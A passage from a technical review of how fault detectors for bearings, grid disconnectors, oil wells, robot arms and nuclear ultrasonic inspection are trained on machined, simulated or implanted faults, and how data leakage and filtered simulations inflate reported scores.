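Every error in both tests confused inner-ring damage with outer-ring damage. The classifiers trained on machined damage put 55 outer-ring recordings in the inner-ring class, but they never classified a damaged bearing as healthy or a healthy one as damaged. These errors would not matter to a maintenance crew that replaces the whole bearing whichever ring is damaged. The evidence for reliable detection is still modest, because the 200 damaged recordings came from only ten bearings. Detecting damage in all ten shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 74%. The absence of false alarms was observed on only one healthy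 bearing.

The type of damage is the most likely reason for the errors in locating it. Both training sets had three bearings with outer-ring damage and three with inner-ring damage, and all the outer-ring test recordings came from the same five worn bearings. No bearing was in the training and test sets at the same time. Lessmeier and colleagues concluded that machined damage is apparently not enough to train a realistic monitoring system.

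The effect of training on wear varied greatly between algorithms, however. The random forest improved from 64.1% to 98.3%, but a nearest-neighbour method stayed at about 63%, and a neural network fell from 65.5% to 44.2%. Lessmeier and colleagues suggest that some algorithms fitted their training data too closely.

Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026) tested transfer from machined to worn damage again, with other algorithms, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*. They report macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned recordings, with 1 being perfect. Their best conventional method and their best neural network both scored about 0.64, so the problem was still not easy after ten years of progress in machine learning.

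### From simulation to machined pits

A single bearing is much easier to simulate than a whole chemical process. In *Development of Bearing Fault Detection Models using Multibody Simulation Training Data* (2026), Giraudo, Di Maggio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino simulated a large industrial bearing with 38 rollers. They ran the model at nine speeds from 120 to 980 rpm, with the bearing either healthy or with a small defect in one of its races. They calculated 23 features from each 1.2-second segment of vibration and trained a small neural network to tell healthy from damaged.

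They then tested the network on vibration from real bearings of the same type. The damaged ones had machined pits 2 mm wide and 0.5 mm deep, near the lower end of the sizes the manufacturer sees in bearings returned from service. The network recognised 84.5% of the damaged segments and 91.2% of the healthy ones. That is a good result for a network trained without recordings of real faults, but at one segment a minute the network would still raise about 127 false alerts a day on a healthy bearing.

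Most of the errors came from inner-race damage at low speed. A slow roller strikes a pit with little energy, and at 120 rpm the shaft turns only about two and a half times during a segment, compared with 20 times at 980 rpm. Longer segments would at least capture more impacts. At high speed the network became slightly less certain about healthy bearings because they vibrated more, which the simulation did not reproduce.

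Giraudo and colleagues may have inflated their scores by the way they rescaled the features. They used each feature's mean and standard deviation, calculated separately for the simulated and the real data, so the values for the real data included the damaged recordings on which they tested the network. Because damaged segments made up similar shares of the two sets (63% of the real data and 71% of the simulated data), the rescaling helped to align them. A plant with a healthy bearing has no damaged recordings to include, so a stricter test would calculate the mean and standard deviation from healthy recordings alone.

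The test also covers only machined pits. Giraudo and colleagues acknowledge that these do not represent the full range of damage in service. They left out roller damage because they had not validated their model for it.

The quality of the simulation also matters. Kahr, Kovács and colleagues (2022), in *Condition Monitoring of Ball Bearings Based on Machine Learning*, used a simpler model that produced vibration about 100 times as strong as a real damaged bearing's, partly because it left out the damping in the housing. They rescaled the simulated signal, added recorded vibration from a healthy bearing and tested the resulting network on bearings with drilled holes. On average, the network gave the appropriate condition a probability of 60.5%, compared with 88.3% for a network trained on measurements. But the second network had trained on recordings from some of the bearings used in the test,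 so the difference probably overstates how much worse it is to train on simulated data.

### From simulation to bearings run to failure

Hemmer, Klausen and colleagues (2019) went beyond machined damage in an earlier study, *Simulation-driven Deep Classification of Bearing Faults from Raw Vibration Data*. They generated trains of impacts at the rates given by the formula and added them to recordings of healthy vibration. They varied the intervals by about 2%, because balls slip a little, and drew the strength and pitch of the ringing from wide ranges rather than guessing the right values. Five neural networks then voted on each recording.

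The first tests used machined damage from the Case Western Reserve University dataset, the most widely used in the field. The networks detected all the faults but misclassified all the ball damage as inner-race damage. They raised no false alarms, but this means little because all the healthy segments, for both training and testing, came from one 20-second recording, cut into one-second windows that started 0.02 seconds apart.

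Hemmer and colleagues also used three tests in which bearings ran until they failed. In the clearest case, an outer-race fault, an independent measure of how spiky the vibration was began to rise at about recording 530. The networks consistently classified the bearing as having outer-race damage from recording 545, but near the end of its life they classified it as healthy again. Hemmer and colleagues suggest that noise masked the regular impacts as the damage spread.

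The same thing happened in a test at 250 turns a minute. Signs of damage were visible from recording 163, and the networks classified the fault as a damaged ball from recording 171. From recording 179 they labelled the bearing healthy again, and they returned to the damaged-ball label only at recording 188, four recordings before the end. When the test finished, the bearing had a pit in the outer race, two damaged balls and heavy damage to the inner race.

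A detector that works on small, isolated pits can therefore fail as the damage becomes severe, and a test on machined pits would not show this. In these cases, keeping the alert on until someone inspected the bearing would have prevented the worst outcome. This rule would not help with a bearing that was already badly worn when monitoring began.

The run-to-failure tests also showed that false alarms are hard to count on a real machine. In the outer-race test, the networks flagged damage in the other bearings on the same shaft. Hemmer and colleagues assumed that vibration from the failing bearing had reached the other sensors. A crew that trusted every alert would have replaced several good bearings. All of this took place on test rigs, and Iunusova and Archenti (2025), in *Lab-to-Field Generalization Gap*, note that models trained on laboratory data often fail to generalise to real workshops.

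### When the model recognises the bearing

Every bearing has small peculiarities of shape and mounting that affect its vibration. If a researcher cuts each bearing's recording into short segments and divides them at random, segments from the same bearing end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by associating these peculiarities with the bearing's label, without learning the signs of damage. The pump study had the same kind of data leakage.

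Segments often overlap too, which makes the problem worse. In *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each segment has 2,048 readings and a new segment starts every 512 readings, so adjacent segments share three quarters of their readings. A random split of such segments would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with artificial data in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. They invented 48 bearings, half of them faulty, and gave each sample three features that responded to the fault and 48 that each identified one bearing. No method could exceed 90.3% accuracy using the fault features alone. Two standard classifiers beat this limit when the test samples came from the training bearings, which they could do only by recognising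 individual bearings. With four or more training bearings, the classifier that scored worse on this leaked test did better on new bearings.

Vieira and colleagues then used real recordings. In earlier studies, scores fell when researchers split the data by bearing, but they may have fallen partly because the split left fewer bearings to train on. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a neural network once and changing only the test data. Their score is the chance that the network ranks a random segment with a given fault above one without it, averaged over the fault types, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results when the network's input was the vibration's frequency spectrum.

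| Source of the test segments | Paderborn (worn) | Case Western (machined) | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 53.3% | 62.4% | 74.8% |
| Training bearings at another load, speed or severity | 92.4% | 100.0% | 81.2% |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 100.0% | 99.9% | 90.1% |

On the Paderborn data, the same network was perfect on bearings it had trained on but performed close to chance on new ones. Changing the load or speed between training and testing did not solve the problem, although many researchers consider this a demanding test.

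Leakage had less effect on the third dataset, from the University of Ottawa. It contains recordings of each of 20 bearings when healthy, then slightly damaged, then severely damaged. Recognising a bearing therefore narrows down the type of fault but does not reveal whether the bearing is healthy. Anyone planning a test with seeded faults can copy this design by recording every part before damaging it.

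The number of different bearings also matters. Vieira and colleagues varied the share of bearings used for training while keeping the amount of Ottawa training data about the same, and scores on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings. The Paderborn and Case Western data showed the same trend. Extra recordings of the same bearing are a poor substitute for more bearings. The study used 1,360 Paderborn recordings from only 17 bearings, and 60 Ottawa recordings. In the main evaluation, where all test bearings were new to the models, the best average score was 80.2% for Paderborn and 93.1% for Ottawa.

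Case Western's data cannot support a fully clean test because they include only one pair of healthy bearings. Any split of the recordings from that pair puts the same healthy bearings in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues worked around this by training on the healthy bearing at one end of the motor and testing on the one at the other end. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) acknowledges that its own Case Western test measures performance under changed operating conditions, not on independent bearings.

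Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on diagnosing bearing faults, and none reported splitting the data by bearing. Eight split it at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its method. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores above 97%. The sample was small and only partly random, but earlier reviews found the same problem in over 90% of papers.

A paper that promises to avoid leakage may also address only part of the problem. Knap and colleagues kept all segments from one recording together, but some of their tests still used the same bearing in both the training and test data. On the Case Western data, their best methods scored 0.99–1.00 at a new motor load. When they held out the bearings with the largest pits they studied, the best scores were only 0.40–0.51. That drop reflects two changes, since both the bearings and the size of the damage were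 new.

### How much of the drop comes from the damage

Leakage alone can explain a fall from a nearly perfect score to one close to guessing. In Vieira and colleagues' experiment, the score fell by 47 percentage points on Paderborn data with only worn damage and by 38 points on Case Western data with only machined damage, so neither fall involved a change in the kind of damage. If a paper reports 99% from a random split and a plant then gets poor results, the split is the first thing to check.

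Training on machined damage instead of worn bearings also lowers accuracy. Lessmeier and colleagues used no bearing for both training and testing in either experiment, so leakage of this kind does not explain their 23-point gap. But the size of the gap depends on the 98.3% for training on worn bearings, which Vieira and colleagues were unable to reproduce. Their best Paderborn score, 80.2%, came from training on 11 healthy and worn bearings, two more than in the original test, and it varied widely with the choice of bearings. It is a ranking score, not an accuracy, so the difference between it and the 98.3% is meaningless. Still, if training on worn bearings works less well than the 2016 result suggests, machined damage lowers accuracy by less than 23 points.

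When Knap and colleagues held out four Paderborn bearings and trained on all the others, including worn ones, the best score was only about 0.36, well below the 0.64 for training on machined damage and testing on worn damage. The lower score does not mean that machined damage is better for training, because the test was harder, with an additional class for damage to both rings and only one test bearing per class.

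A direct comparison would be to train one model on machined bearings and another on the same number of worn ones, then test both on the same unseen worn bearings. Missed faults and false alarms should be counted separately from errors about which ring is damaged, because the 2016 gap consisted entirely of ring errors. Repeating the experiment with three, six and nine damaged training bearings would show whether using more machined bearings can make up for their difference from worn ones. The Paderborn dataset, with 12 machined and 14 worn bearings, is large enough for a small version of this experiment, but its six healthy bearings are too few to measure false alarms well.

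## Power switchgear and oil wells: faults produced by simulators

Engineers can simulate a bearing fault with one formula for the rate of impacts, but for a high-voltage switch or an offshore oil well they have to model the whole system. They can then produce thousands of faults that nobody could safely stage, though a detector's score on those faults can be a poor predictor of its performance on real equipment. In one study of a grid switch, the neural network with the best score on simulated faults missed all seven tests on a real switch. Detectors trained on a simulated robot arm did no better than guessing on the real one.

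### How a simulator makes a fault

Take the electric motor that closes a switch. At steady speed, two equations describe it:

voltage = resistance × current + *k* × speed

*k* × current = load + friction

Suppose the supply is 220 volts, the resistance is 10 ohms, *k* is 1, the load is 3 newton-metres and friction adds 1. The motor then draws 4 amps and turns at 180 radians a second. To simulate a worn motor, an engineer doubles the friction and solves the equations again. The current rises to 5 amps and the speed falls to 170, so the switch takes 6% longer to close. An overlay that only raised the recorded current by 25% would leave the closing time unchanged, but this motor cannot draw more current from the same supply without slowing down.

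The relationship between simulated current and speed is only as accurate as the simulator's equations. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so if the worn motor runs 50 degrees hotter, its resistance is 12 ohms and its speed is 160 rather than 170. The engineer also has to add noise, because computed readings are smoother than real sensor readings.

*Synthetic Monitoring Data Generation for Fault Detection in Wind Turbines* (Custodio, Melani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a 5-megawatt turbine. The researchers removed 1%, 3% or 5% of one blade's mass near the tip, as lightning damage might, and recomputed the turbine's behaviour in nine wind conditions. Losing 1%, about 175 kg, produces a force of 17.6 kilonewtons that rotates with the blades, and the simulator calculates how this shakes the housing at the top of the tower in three directions. But they modelled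 only the missing mass, while a real blade without its tip would also lose lift. They also note that the simulator's developers did not originally intend it for faulty turbines.

### A high-voltage switch with weights on its arms

A disconnector isolates part of a grid so that crews can work on it safely. Each one has about 0.29 major failures per 100 years, according to *Synthetic Data* by Kahlen, Muhlbeier and colleagues. A grid with 1,000 disconnectors would need ten years to collect the 29 failures required for a test in which the detector misses none.

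Kahlen and colleagues studied a 245-kilovolt switch whose motor unfolds a pair of jointed arms upward until they touch an overhead conductor. They monitored the motor's current during closing and extracted 51 features, such as the height and timing of its peaks. They recorded 61 normal closings, with the contact above the switch at different heights. Then they fitted a model of the motor and arms to these measurements, which gave a normal range for each of the model's parameters.

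For normal simulations, they drew parameter values at random from those ranges. For faults, they moved a parameter 5 to 25 standard deviations from its normal average. The seven faults included friction in the motor, friction in the arm joints, a change in the arms' elasticity and an unsteady supply voltage. They ran 2,500 simulations of each fault and 2,500 of normal operation, for a total of 20,000.

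A standard deviation here measures how much a parameter varies between healthy closings, so a fault of many standard deviations can still be mild. If the standard deviation of friction is 1% of its normal value, a fault of 25 standard deviations raises friction by only 25%, far less than the increase in a gearbox that is about to seize.

The researchers compared neural networks, fuzzy-logic systems (which combine graded rules such as "the current is rather high") and simple limits on each feature. They chose among many versions using two scores. One was the share of normal measurements that a detector classified correctly. The other covered the simulations and gave each normal case 20 times the weight of a fault, because false alarms lead to expensive inspections:

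score = (20 × normal cases correct + faults correct) / (20 × all normal cases + all faults)

They also varied the definition of a fault. The next table shows the leading detectors when only shifts of more than 15 standard deviations counted as faults.

| Detector | Best simulation score with every normal measurement correct | Best simulation score overall | Normal measurements correct at that score |
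|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limits | 0.919 | 0.924 | 55% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.923 | 0.969 | 60% |
| Neural network | 0.997 | 0.998 | 82% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the 17,500 altered simulations have shifts below 15 standard deviations and so count as normal, giving 11,250 normal cases and 8,750 faults in total. If the score covers all 20,000 cases, a program that never raised an alert would get 0.963. Only the neural networks beat that without misclassifying a normal measurement.

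The normal measurements, which were real recordings, did expose some bad detectors. When any shift above 5 standard deviations counted as a fault, the network with the best simulation score, 0.999, classified every normal measurement as faulty.

For the final test, Kahlen and colleagues attached weights to the arms of the real disconnector. The table shows how many closings each network classified as faulty.

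| Added weight | Closings | Network with the best simulation score | Network S1 | Network S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 kg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13.6 kg | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 18.1 kg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.6 kg | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers chose S1 and S2 because their responses to the weights were plausible. A grid operator with only normal measurements and simulations could not have made that choice, and might well have installed the network that missed everything. The success of S1 and S2 is therefore weaker evidence than if the researchers had chosen them beforehand.

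Of all the neural networks trained with the 15-deviation definition, 65.7% raised more alerts as the weight increased, 15.0% never responded and 19.3% responded in no sensible order. The fuzzy systems had performed worse than the networks on simulated data, yet 92.2% of them raised more alerts as the weight increased. This comparison uses only the seven weighted closings, so it does not account for false alarms.

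### Whether added weight is a severe fault

Kahlen and colleagues used weight to imitate ice on the arms, badly corroded joints or a damaged supporting spring. Ice is the best match, and it had caused the grid operator a major malfunction. Weight was not among the seven simulated faults, so the test shows that some detectors can respond to a fault they were not trained on.

But ice can also freeze the joints or coat the contact, and corrosion resists movement in both directions, whereas a weight helps the arms move down. The team recorded its normal closings at 4 to 8.8 °C, so the detectors' false-alarm rate in freezing weather, when ice can form and grease is stiffer, is unknown.

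The weights also may not reproduce severe faults. About 70% of major disconnector failures leave the switch unable to open or close, and many start in the control circuits or other parts that a weight does not affect. Tests with weights are therefore better evidence about early mechanical trouble than about a jammed switch. Even the result for 22.6 kg comes from only three closings of one disconnector.

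### Real, simulated and hand-drawn oil-well events

Petrobras, Brazil's state-owned oil company, had records of real faults in its offshore wells, but few of some kinds. *A realistic and public dataset with rare undesirable real events* (Vargas, Munaro and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the company's public 3W dataset, which added simulated events and events that experts drew by hand. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, and the journal article followed in April 2026. The table gives the number of records in version 2.0.0, with the 2019 number in brackets where it differs.

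| Type of record | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 (597) | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden rise in water and sediment | 4 (5) | 114 | 10 |
| Unwanted closure of the downhole safety valve | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Severe slugging (regular surges of liquid and gas) | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Flow instability | 343 (344) | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 (12) | 439 | 0 |
| Quick restriction in the production choke, a control valve | 6 | 215 | 0 |
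| Mineral scale in the production choke | 36 (4) | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 14 (3) | 81 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 57 (0) | 150 (0) | 0 |
| Total | 1,119 (1,025) | 1,089 (939) | 20 |

A score that mixes simulated and real events can be badly misleading. A detector that recognised all 439 simulated losses of productivity and missed all 11 real ones would have a detection rate of 97.6%.

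The simulated records all come from one model of one well, although the real records cover 42 wells. Petrobras used OLGA, a commercial simulator of oil and gas flow, and varied its main settings gradually. It imitated hydrate, an ice-like solid that can block a line, by closing a simulated valve at a constant rate. This may reproduce the pressure changes caused by a steadily growing blockage, but not those caused by a blockage that forms unevenly or partly breaks away.

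For the hand-drawn records, an expert sketched each sensor's curve on a printed chart, and software scanned it. This method uses knowledge that nobody has written down as equations, but the relations among the sensors depend on the expert's judgement. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the drawings cover only well-known patterns and may contain the expert's bias.

A classifier could also learn to recognise the source of a record instead of the fault. The simulated records contain no noise or frozen sensors, and they have no values for the 20 variables that version 2.0.0 added. Every record of fully normal operation is real. A model that labels whole records could therefore treat unusually clean data as a sign of a fault, much as the bearing classifiers recognised individual bearings.

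In 2019, Vargas and colleagues proposed a benchmark that could reveal this problem. It holds out one real event at a time and trains on seven mixes of the other records, including simulated events alone and drawn events alone. They restricted it to water rises and mineral scale. Only the water events allow the full comparison, because the dataset has no simulated scale. *3W Dataset*, the project's original repository, has baseline results. But there are only five real water events, so even a perfect score after training on simulations would show only that the detection rate is above 55%.

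Version 2.0.0 has enough real events for a more informative test. Researchers could train a detector on the 150 simulated service-line hydrates and test it on the 57 real ones. Detecting all 57 would show a detection rate above 94% if the events were independent, but several events from one well would provide less evidence. Researchers could also train a detector on the ten drawings of mineral scale and test it on 36 real cases. They should measure false alarms on normal records from wells not used in training.

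The growth in real events came from labelling more records from more wells. *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, a post about the project, argues that rare events would become less rare if several oil companies contributed labelled data. For choke scale, going from 4 real cases to 36 probably improves a test more than several hundred extra simulations of one well would.

### Keeping only faults that leave a trace

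Dataset makers also choose which simulations to keep. In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) simulated five robot arms that pick up a part and put it down elsewhere. They kept a simulated fault only if it left a measurable physical trace, such as a dropped part, a failed task, an emergency stop, or motor torque that exceeded its normal range by 15%.

Of 37,500 simulated faults, 31,428 passed all the checks. Another 5,138 failed because they left no trace, and most of the remaining 934 failed for other reasons, such as an incomplete recording. Pass rates varied greatly between types of fault. Almost every case in which the gripper dropped the part passed, but motor miscommutation, in which current reaches the motor's windings at the wrong moments, passed in only 439 of 1,250 cases on the smallest arm.

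If *q* is the share of faults that pass, the detection rate on all faults is

*D* = *q* × (rate on kept faults) + (1 − *q*) × (rate on dropped faults).

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the kept faults and 10% of the faults without a clear trace. For the next table, suppose also that all the rejected miscommutation cases were too faint.

| Faults | Kept | Dropped as too faint | Rate on kept faults | Rate on all |
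|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 31,428 | 5,138 | 95% | 83% |
| Miscommutation, smallest arm | 439 | 811 | 95% | 40% |

The detector is the same in both columns, so the higher figure comes entirely from removing difficult cases. The rule is also partly circular, because an ordinary torque limit set 15% above the normal range would catch every fault that passed because of its peak torque. Similarly, a one-line rule could reproduce the labels in the Gulf pump study.

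Petersen and colleagues wanted every fault label to correspond to a physical effect. If a simulated obstacle stands just outside the arm's path, the arm never touches it and the recording is normal. Labelling that recording faulty would teach a classifier to raise false alarms, and would count a missed fault against a detector that correctly reported none. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule favours faults that are easier to detect.

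But an early crack can be real without affecting any sensor, and a test should count it as a miss. Engineers can tell this case from a failed injection because a simulator also records data that the detector doesn't receive. They could keep a fault if the arm touched the obstacle or the friction changed, whatever the sensors showed. They should also report the share of faults that pass this check and the detection rate at each severity.

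The disconnector study had a similar problem, although it discarded nothing. When Kahlen and colleagues counted only shifts of more than 15 standard deviations as faults, a detector that ignored a shift of 14 was scored as correctly reporting normal operation. Their combined measure of neural-network performance rose from 0.668 with the 5-deviation definition to 0.998 with the 15-deviation one, partly because the task was easier.

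### Checking a simulator against real data

A first check is to compare simulated normal operation with real recordings that the engineers did not use to fit the model. Kahlen and colleagues instead used the same 61 closings from which they had derived the parameters. The summary figures differed by only 5.6% on average, but the simulated current lacked the clear peak that real arms produce on their way up, and the upper end of the range for the peak's timing was 32% too high. The motor lifts any added weight during this movement, so a small average difference can hide an error in the part of the closing that matters most for detecting that weight.

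A simulator that matches normal operation well can also fail on faults. In Petersen and colleagues' study, a model trained only on simulations identified which stage of its task a real robot was performing, with 67–76% of the accuracy of a model trained on real data. Fault detectors trained on the same simulator did not work on real robots. On the smallest arm, a detector trained on simulated faults had a ranking score of 0.947 on other simulated faults but 0.459 on real ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

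The simulator had known errors that affected faults directly. Its controller should have compensated for the weight of the part in the gripper, but the compensation had the wrong sign and added the weight instead.

The second check is to predict the sensor readings for a mild, reversible fault with the simulator, then create that fault on the real machine and compare. A disconnector's owner could do this with small weights or a slightly reduced supply voltage. Petersen and colleagues used real data from a robot carrying a 1.2 kg box instead of a 0.6 kg one to correct their simulator. Detectors trained on the corrected simulations scored 0.91–0.98 on the real motor current, up from 0.61.

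But that correction used real recordings of the target fault, and plants lack such recordings for severe faults. It also did not carry over to a second robot from another manufacturer, where an added load shifted the motor current in the opposite direction and the score on current was 0.42.

A simulator that is accurate for mild faults may still be wrong about severe ones, because very different equations can give nearly the same answer when a fault is small. Suppose one model predicts that a weight of *w* kilograms raises a motor's current by 0.1*w* amps, and another predicts 0.1*w* + 0.0001*w*³.

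| Added weight | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.5 A | 0.51 A |
| 10 kg | 1.0 A | 1.1 A |
| 50 kg | 5.0 A | 17.5 A |

If the measurements are accurate to 0.2 amps, tests up to 10 kg cannot show which model is right. Both may be wrong at 50 kg, since the motor could stall and a protective switch could cut its power. The current would then fall to zero, whereas both models predict a large rise.

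Kahlen and colleagues assume that their model holds for low-intensity faults, and they say that it cannot simulate drastic faults that completely change how the equipment behaves. They argue that simple statistical methods can find large deviations, so machine learning is needed mainly for small ones. This is reasonable for a fault that grows slowly and that staff repair at the first alert, but it does not cover a part that snaps without first developing a milder fault. Severe damage is also not always easier to detect. In the run-to-failure tests on bearings, neural networks began to classify failing bearings as healthy again as the damage spread.

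In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for rocket-engine valves on simulated data only. They call this a first step and plan to continue on a test bench where electric motors drive real valves. Equipment that an operator is about to scrap may be the most useful for studying severe faults. A grid company could load the arms of an old disconnector until it no longer closes, then compare the recorded current with what its engineers had predicted before the test.

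## Nuclear ultrasonic inspection: implanted flaw signals

Inspectors of nuclear reactors can record the echo of a real crack and copy it into scans of undamaged metal, so the added signal is measured rather than calculated by a simulator. A machine-learning system trained partly on such copies found every flaw in a blind test, then screened inspection data at a Swedish plant in 2025. But in research for the US nuclear regulator, networks trained on data from one steel plate recognised 97% of the flaw images from one pipe and none from another.

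### Four miles of echoes

In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal, and a crack reflects part of each pulse. Software plots the strength of the returning sound against time at each probe position. These plots, placed side by side, form an image in which a crack appears as a bright patch. The grain of a weld also scatters sound, so the inspector has to distinguish cracks from this background noise.

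Nearly all images from nuclear ultrasonic inspections show no crack. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes inspecting a reactor's steel lid, which has 60 to 80 openings for the tubes used to control the reaction. The data for one lid would stretch about four miles, and perhaps a quarter of an inch of it deserves a closer look. Analysts spend about 90 minutes on each opening, or 90 to 120 hours per lid, working in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down.

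A missed crack can grow until radioactive coolant leaks out. An inspection at the North Anna plant in Virginia missed significant flaws. PNNL, a US government laboratory, could not determine exactly why, partly because the inspectors had used a manual method that leaves almost no data to review.

Cracked samples are scarce because parts from reactors may be radioactive, and mock-ups with artificial cracks are expensive and usually suit only one kind of inspection. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) describes the cost of making more than 100 physical flaws at random places in a weld as enormous. Fault examples are therefore scarce for classifiers of ultrasonic scans, as they are for pump fault detectors.

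### Copying a crack

Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, started with a stainless-steel pipe weld containing three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The Finnish company Trueflaw had seeded these faults by thermal fatigue, repeatedly heating and cooling the metal until it cracked, so they were real cracks rather than saw cuts.

Software compared the scan over each crack, point by point, with a scan of sound metal. The difference is the crack's own echo, which the software can add to a clean stretch of scan elsewhere. In simplified form,

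new scan = clean scan + *k* × (scan over the crack − scan of sound metal),

where *k* sets the strength of the copy. Suppose one point reads 70 over the crack and 20 over sound metal, so the crack contributes 50. A half-strength copy placed where the clean scan reads 30 gives 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 55. Adding is reasonable because echoes from different places in the metal largely pass through one another unchanged.

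The researchers generated 20,000 images for training and validation. They also copied clean patches of weld onto other clean patches and labelled the results uncracked. Without this step, the network might have learned to recognise traces of the copying, just as a classifier of oil-well records could recognise simulated data by their lack of noise.

Virkkunen and colleagues weakened a crack's echo to represent a smaller crack, on the basis that echo strength matters most for detection. The size assigned to each copy therefore depends on how strength is assumed to vary with depth. If sizes are assigned as if strength were proportional to depth, but in real cracks it is proportional to depth squared, a detector that can only just find a half-strength copy of a 4 mm crack would appear to find 2 mm cracks, when its real limit is 2.8 mm. Because the team only scaled echoes down, the copies also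 could not represent a crack deeper than the deepest original, which was 8.6 mm.

### Detection as a function of crack size

Deep cracks are usually easier to find than shallow ones, so inspectors use a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of detecting a crack of each size *a*. A common version is the logistic curve

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*α* + *β* ln *a*))),

where *β* sets how steeply detection improves with size and *α* shifts the curve sideways. Engineers test the detector on flaws of many sizes, record each as a hit or a miss, and choose the *α* and *β* that make the observed results most probable. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* explains why this is better than grouping flaws by size and calculating the share found in each group. Narrow groups contain too few flaws, and wide ones blur the effect of size.

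With *α* = −1.62, *β* = 4 and sizes in millimetres, the detector finds 17% of 1 mm cracks, 76% of 2 mm cracks and 94% of 3 mm cracks. The size it finds 90% of the time, *a*₉₀, is

*a*₉₀ = exp((ln 9 − *α*)/*β*) = 2.6 mm,

since a 90% chance means odds of nine to one.

The *a*₉₀ of 2.6 mm is an estimate, so engineers quote *a*₉₀/₉₅, the upper 95% confidence limit on *a*₉₀. If the standard error of ln *a*₉₀ is 0.15, the limit is 2.6 × exp(1.645 × 0.15), or 3.3 mm. Testing four times as many flaws would roughly halve the standard error and lower the limit to 2.9 mm, with no change in the detector. A report from ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, recommends at least 60 flaws for a curve based on hits and misses.

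### A perfect score on three cracks

Virkkunen and colleagues tested their network and three experienced inspectors on the same 200 new images, 86 of which contained cracks.

| | False calls | *a*₉₀/₉₅ (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 0.9 (smallest crack found) |
| Inspector 2 | 917 | 2.7 |
| Inspector 1 | 36 | 3.0 |
| Inspector 3 | 2 | 5.6 |

The network found all 86 cracks, and the paper calls its performance superhuman, but the comparison with human inspectors is less direct than it looks. A logistic curve cannot be fitted to results with no misses, so the researchers added 30 artificial misses of zero-size cracks to the results of the network and every inspector. For the network, they then reported the size of the smallest crack it had found, which is not a confidence limit. The tasks also seem to have differed, because the network gave one answer per image and could have made at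 most 114 false calls, while Inspector 2 made 917 and must have marked several places in some images.

More importantly, every image came from the three cracks that the network had trained on. If the 86 detections were independent, they would show a detection rate above 96%, but detecting three cracks out of three shows only that the rate is above 37%. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks cannot represent natural variation, and they did not expect the network, as it stood, to work on cracks in general.

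### Training on one flaw and testing on another

Later experiments kept some flaws out of the training data. One used a mock-up of a weld between two different metals, with five cracks 2–26 mm in size and a 6 mm notch cut by an electric spark. Networks trained on implanted copies of small flaws also found the larger ones, but the reverse was not true. The value of *a*₉₀/₉₅ was 1.05 mm when the training data included copies of the 2 and 3 mm cracks, 3.45 mm when the smallest original was 6 mm, and 7.65 mm when it was 17 mm.

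The kind of flaw used for training also mattered. A network trained only on copies of the notch found the 6 mm crack and the larger ones. A network trained only on copies of the 6 mm crack missed the smaller cracks and barely detected the notch. The 6 mm crack's echo had two peaks and the notch's had one, so the network may have learned a feature peculiar to that crack. With so few original flaws, training on a plain notch can work better than training on a crack, unlike in the Paderborn bearing tests.

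Simulated notches gave the worst results. A network trained on them made 131 false calls and missed real flaws of every type, including some of the largest. Removing the smallest simulated notches cut the false calls to 78, but the network still missed large flaws. The researchers had kept the simulation simple, and a more detailed one might do better. However, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that ultrasonic simulations often disagree with experiments.

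*An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023), written for the NRC, reports tests of transfer between physical flaws. Plates A and B each had four saw cuts, pipe C had three thermal fatigue cracks, and pipe D had three thermal fatigue cracks and four saw cuts. The percentages below are shares of images, and each flaw appears in many images.

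| Trained on | Tested on | Flaw images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate A | Plate B | 83% | 5% |
| Plate A | Pipe D | 89% | 14% |
| Plate A | Pipe C | 31% | 8% |
| Plates A and B | Pipe C | 95% | 50% |
| Pipe C | Plate B | 100% | 99% |
| Pipe C | Pipe D | 0% | 0% |
| Cracks in pipe D | Saw cuts in pipe D | 92% | 11% |
| Cracks in pipe D | Pipe C | 0% | 0% |

The network trained on saw cuts did well on the cracks in pipe D, so the difference between a cut and a crack was not the main obstacle. The cracks in pipe C were relatively small and lay on the far side of the weld, so the sound had to cross it to reach them. Adding plate B to the training data helped the network find these cracks, but the network then also flagged half the clean images.

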